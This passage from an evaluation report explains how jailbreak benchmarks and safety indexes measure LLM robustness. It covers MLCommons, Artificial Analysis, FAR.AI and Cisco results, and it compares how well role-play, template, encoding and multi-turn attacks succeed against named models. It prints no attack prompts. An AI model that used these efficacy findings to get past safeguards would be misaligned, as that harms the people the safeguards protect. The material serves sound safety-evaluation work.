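For the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, published in October 2026, Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories, to eight open-weight systems. They sent each request in its plain form and again after rewriting it with known single-turn jailbreaks. Comparing the two results separates the effect of the attacks from the system's willingness to answer the plain request. If a system gives unsafe answers to 22% of the rewritten requests, the attacks account for much more of that rate when its rate on plain requests is 2% than when it is 20%.

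The benchmark averages over its attacks, whereas an attacker would choose the best one. Across the eight systems, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks, direct commands to ignore the rules and small changes to the text each did so less than 15% of the time. The overall rate of 18.65% is about half the rate for role-play and template attacks alone.

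Averaging may also help explain why three systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, appeared safer under attack than without it. An attacker can always send the plain request, so access to jailbreaks cannot reduce the worst-case ASR. Maple and colleagues suggest that the systems may have failed to understand some rewritten requests or recognised them as jailbreaks, or that the judge may have misread the answers, and they call for further investigation. FAR.AI's public jailbreak worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every case, though on a different set of requests, which is another reason not to treat the negative figure as a sign of security.

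To grade a system, the benchmark divides its rate of unsafe responses by that of a fixed reference system:

$$S^{*} = \frac{S_{\text{system}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}$$

A system's grade depends on the ratio of its unsafe rate to the reference's. A ratio of 0.5 or less is "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", and 3 or more is "Poor". The exception is "Excellent", which requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%. Under attack, both measured rates are lower bounds, so their ratio can be too high or too low. For example, a system with a measured rate of 5% is "Very Good" if the reference's rate is 10%. But if stronger attacks broke both in 60% of cases, the ratio would be 1 and the grade would be "Good".

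The attacks may also fit some systems better than others. MLCommons chose its attack settings by testing them on three models. One of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also used in generating one of the attacks and later appeared in the ranking. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the model look worse, although they calculate that removing that attack would not change its grade.

Differences in general capability can also distort the ranking. A weak model may reply harmlessly to an encoded request because it cannot decode it, and a later, more capable version could be vulnerable to the same attack. But Conley and Chang cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on fixed adversarial tests rise with general capability. A higher rank may therefore partly reflect greater capability.

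Maple and colleagues say that the benchmark covers known classes of attack and does not develop new ones. They keep the exact attacks private so that developers cannot train against them. They advise against reading the unsafe-response rates as precise, because the automated judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses in calibration. They consider the judge stable enough for relative grades, but this is true only if its errors affect all systems similarly.

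### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

In December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that covers 56 models. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques". One of the public evaluations is a version of FORTRESS, which Scale AI's *Fortress* describes as a collection of more than 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts, each paired with a harmless request on a similar subject.

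The index is meant to simulate how "a motivated actor" could approach each model. Artificial Analysis therefore tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without separate safety filters, which matches the access real attackers have. But a motivated attacker would go beyond common techniques and could also change the weights of an open-weight model, so the results are lower bounds on the threat from such an attacker. Artificial Analysis calls the current version "just a starting point" and plans to add more sophisticated techniques.

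The index also measures more than resistance to attack. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to refusals. If it counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would rank first.

A combined score can still hide the difference that matters most to a security team. Suppose refusals of harmful requests make up two-thirds of the score and answers to harmless ones make up the rest. Model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones, for a score of 91.7. Model B refuses 95% and answers 80%, for a score of 90. Model A ranks higher although it fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests, twice the rate of Model B. Scale AI avoids this problem on its own FORTRESS leaderboard by ranking models on risk and showing the rate of unnecessary refusals beside it.

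### When the order can be trusted

Two systems can be ranked with certainty when the bounds on their worst-case errors don't overlap. In the verification study described earlier, one digit classifier had a proven worst-case error of 4.38% and another had one of at least 14.36%, so their order is certain. A third network had a slightly lower error under attack than either, but its worst-case error was only proven to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%, so it could be better or worse than the network at 4.38%.

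Language models have no comparable proofs, so testers have to look for a ranking that holds when they change the attack. In Cisco's results, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off was highly vulnerable to all five families of multi-turn strategy. Turning reasoning on lowered its ASR in both tests, from 34% to 24% for single messages and from 88% to 43% for conversations. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the reasoning version is harder to attack, and much better evidence than either test alone.

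The ranking should also hold at different attempt budgets. Suppose system A fails on 2% of attempts for half the cases and never on the rest, while system B fails on 0.5% of attempts for every case. B looks safer after one attempt, with an ASR of 0.5% against A's 1%, but after thousands of attempts B's ASR approaches 100%, while A's never exceeds 50%.

Agreement between tests is weaker evidence for a ranking when the tests share the same attacks. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro under both random and expert-guided search. Timm and colleagues add that the order stayed the same under other ways of estimating the cost of a jailbreak. For Grok and Gemini, the success rates from the two searches had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the five subject areas. However, both searches drew on the same 67 building blocks, and neither adapted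 its attacks to the target's replies, so a new type of attack could still change the order.

Cisco's test provides more independent support because its attackers did respond to the models. It used earlier versions, but the Grok and Gemini models again had the three highest multi-turn rates. Together, the two studies make it likely that these generations of Grok and Gemini were easier to jailbreak than the Claude and GPT models of the time. They are weaker evidence about later versions, since a developer can add a new filter with any release.

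Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, has announced a public tracker with 17 separate benchmarks, covering prompt injection among other risks. With separate results, readers can check whether a model ranks similarly across risks. Gray Swan also runs continuing contests among its community of more than 23,000 testers to find new attack techniques for the benchmarks, which should keep them useful for longer as developers learn the old techniques.

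### Regressions and minimum standards

Fixed attacks are practical even when they cannot rank systems, because they cost little to run and anyone with the same prompts and settings can repeat them. Cisco's single-turn test takes 2,006 messages per model. The automated search that Nasr and colleagues used takes up to 800 queries per case, so it could need about 1.6 million queries for a set of that size. Few organisations would pay for that every time they update a model.

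A test that takes little effort to run works well for catching regressions, where a new version of a system handles a known attack worse than the old one did. If a fixed attack's ASR rises from 5% to 30%, people who copy known attacks will succeed more often, which is reason enough to delay a release. The worst-case ASR may not have changed, because the old version might have been equally vulnerable to another attack. A fall from 30% to 5% is less informative, since the developer may have blocked only that attack.

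Regression tests are most useful when they report results by subject. FAR.AI's expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, it found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. The biology result alone would have suggested broad progress, but the developer still had work to do in the other four areas.

Conley and Chang propose holding back a release if the ASR rises by more than 3 points for any of the three most successful attack methods or the three weakest content types. They chose 3 points because it exceeds the largest margin of error for a model's full single-turn score, 2.11 points. The margins for a single method or content type are wider because each covers only some of the prompts. If both versions had a true ASR of 30% and each were tested on 200 prompts with independent results, a rise of more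 than 3 points would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Sending identical prompts to both versions reduces this noise, but teams should still repeat the test before attributing a rise to the new version.

Comparisons over time also require the test to stay the same. The average Resilience Gap in MLCommons' benchmark fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn that this is not direct evidence of safer models, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed. A benchmark that adds new attacks to keep up with attackers can preserve the comparison by running the old set alongside the new one for a while.

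Fixed attacks can also define a minimum that every system must meet. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which known or easily found jailbreaks must not reliably produce usable help with weapons of mass destruction, explosives or cyberattacks. A model that fails falls short of the state of the art, since other developers already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks. Timm and colleagues state that passing does not guarantee a secure model, because the standard omits many attacks, including those that adapt to the target.

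If the success rate of a genuine, realistic attack exceeds a company's limit, the system fails regardless of how other systems score.
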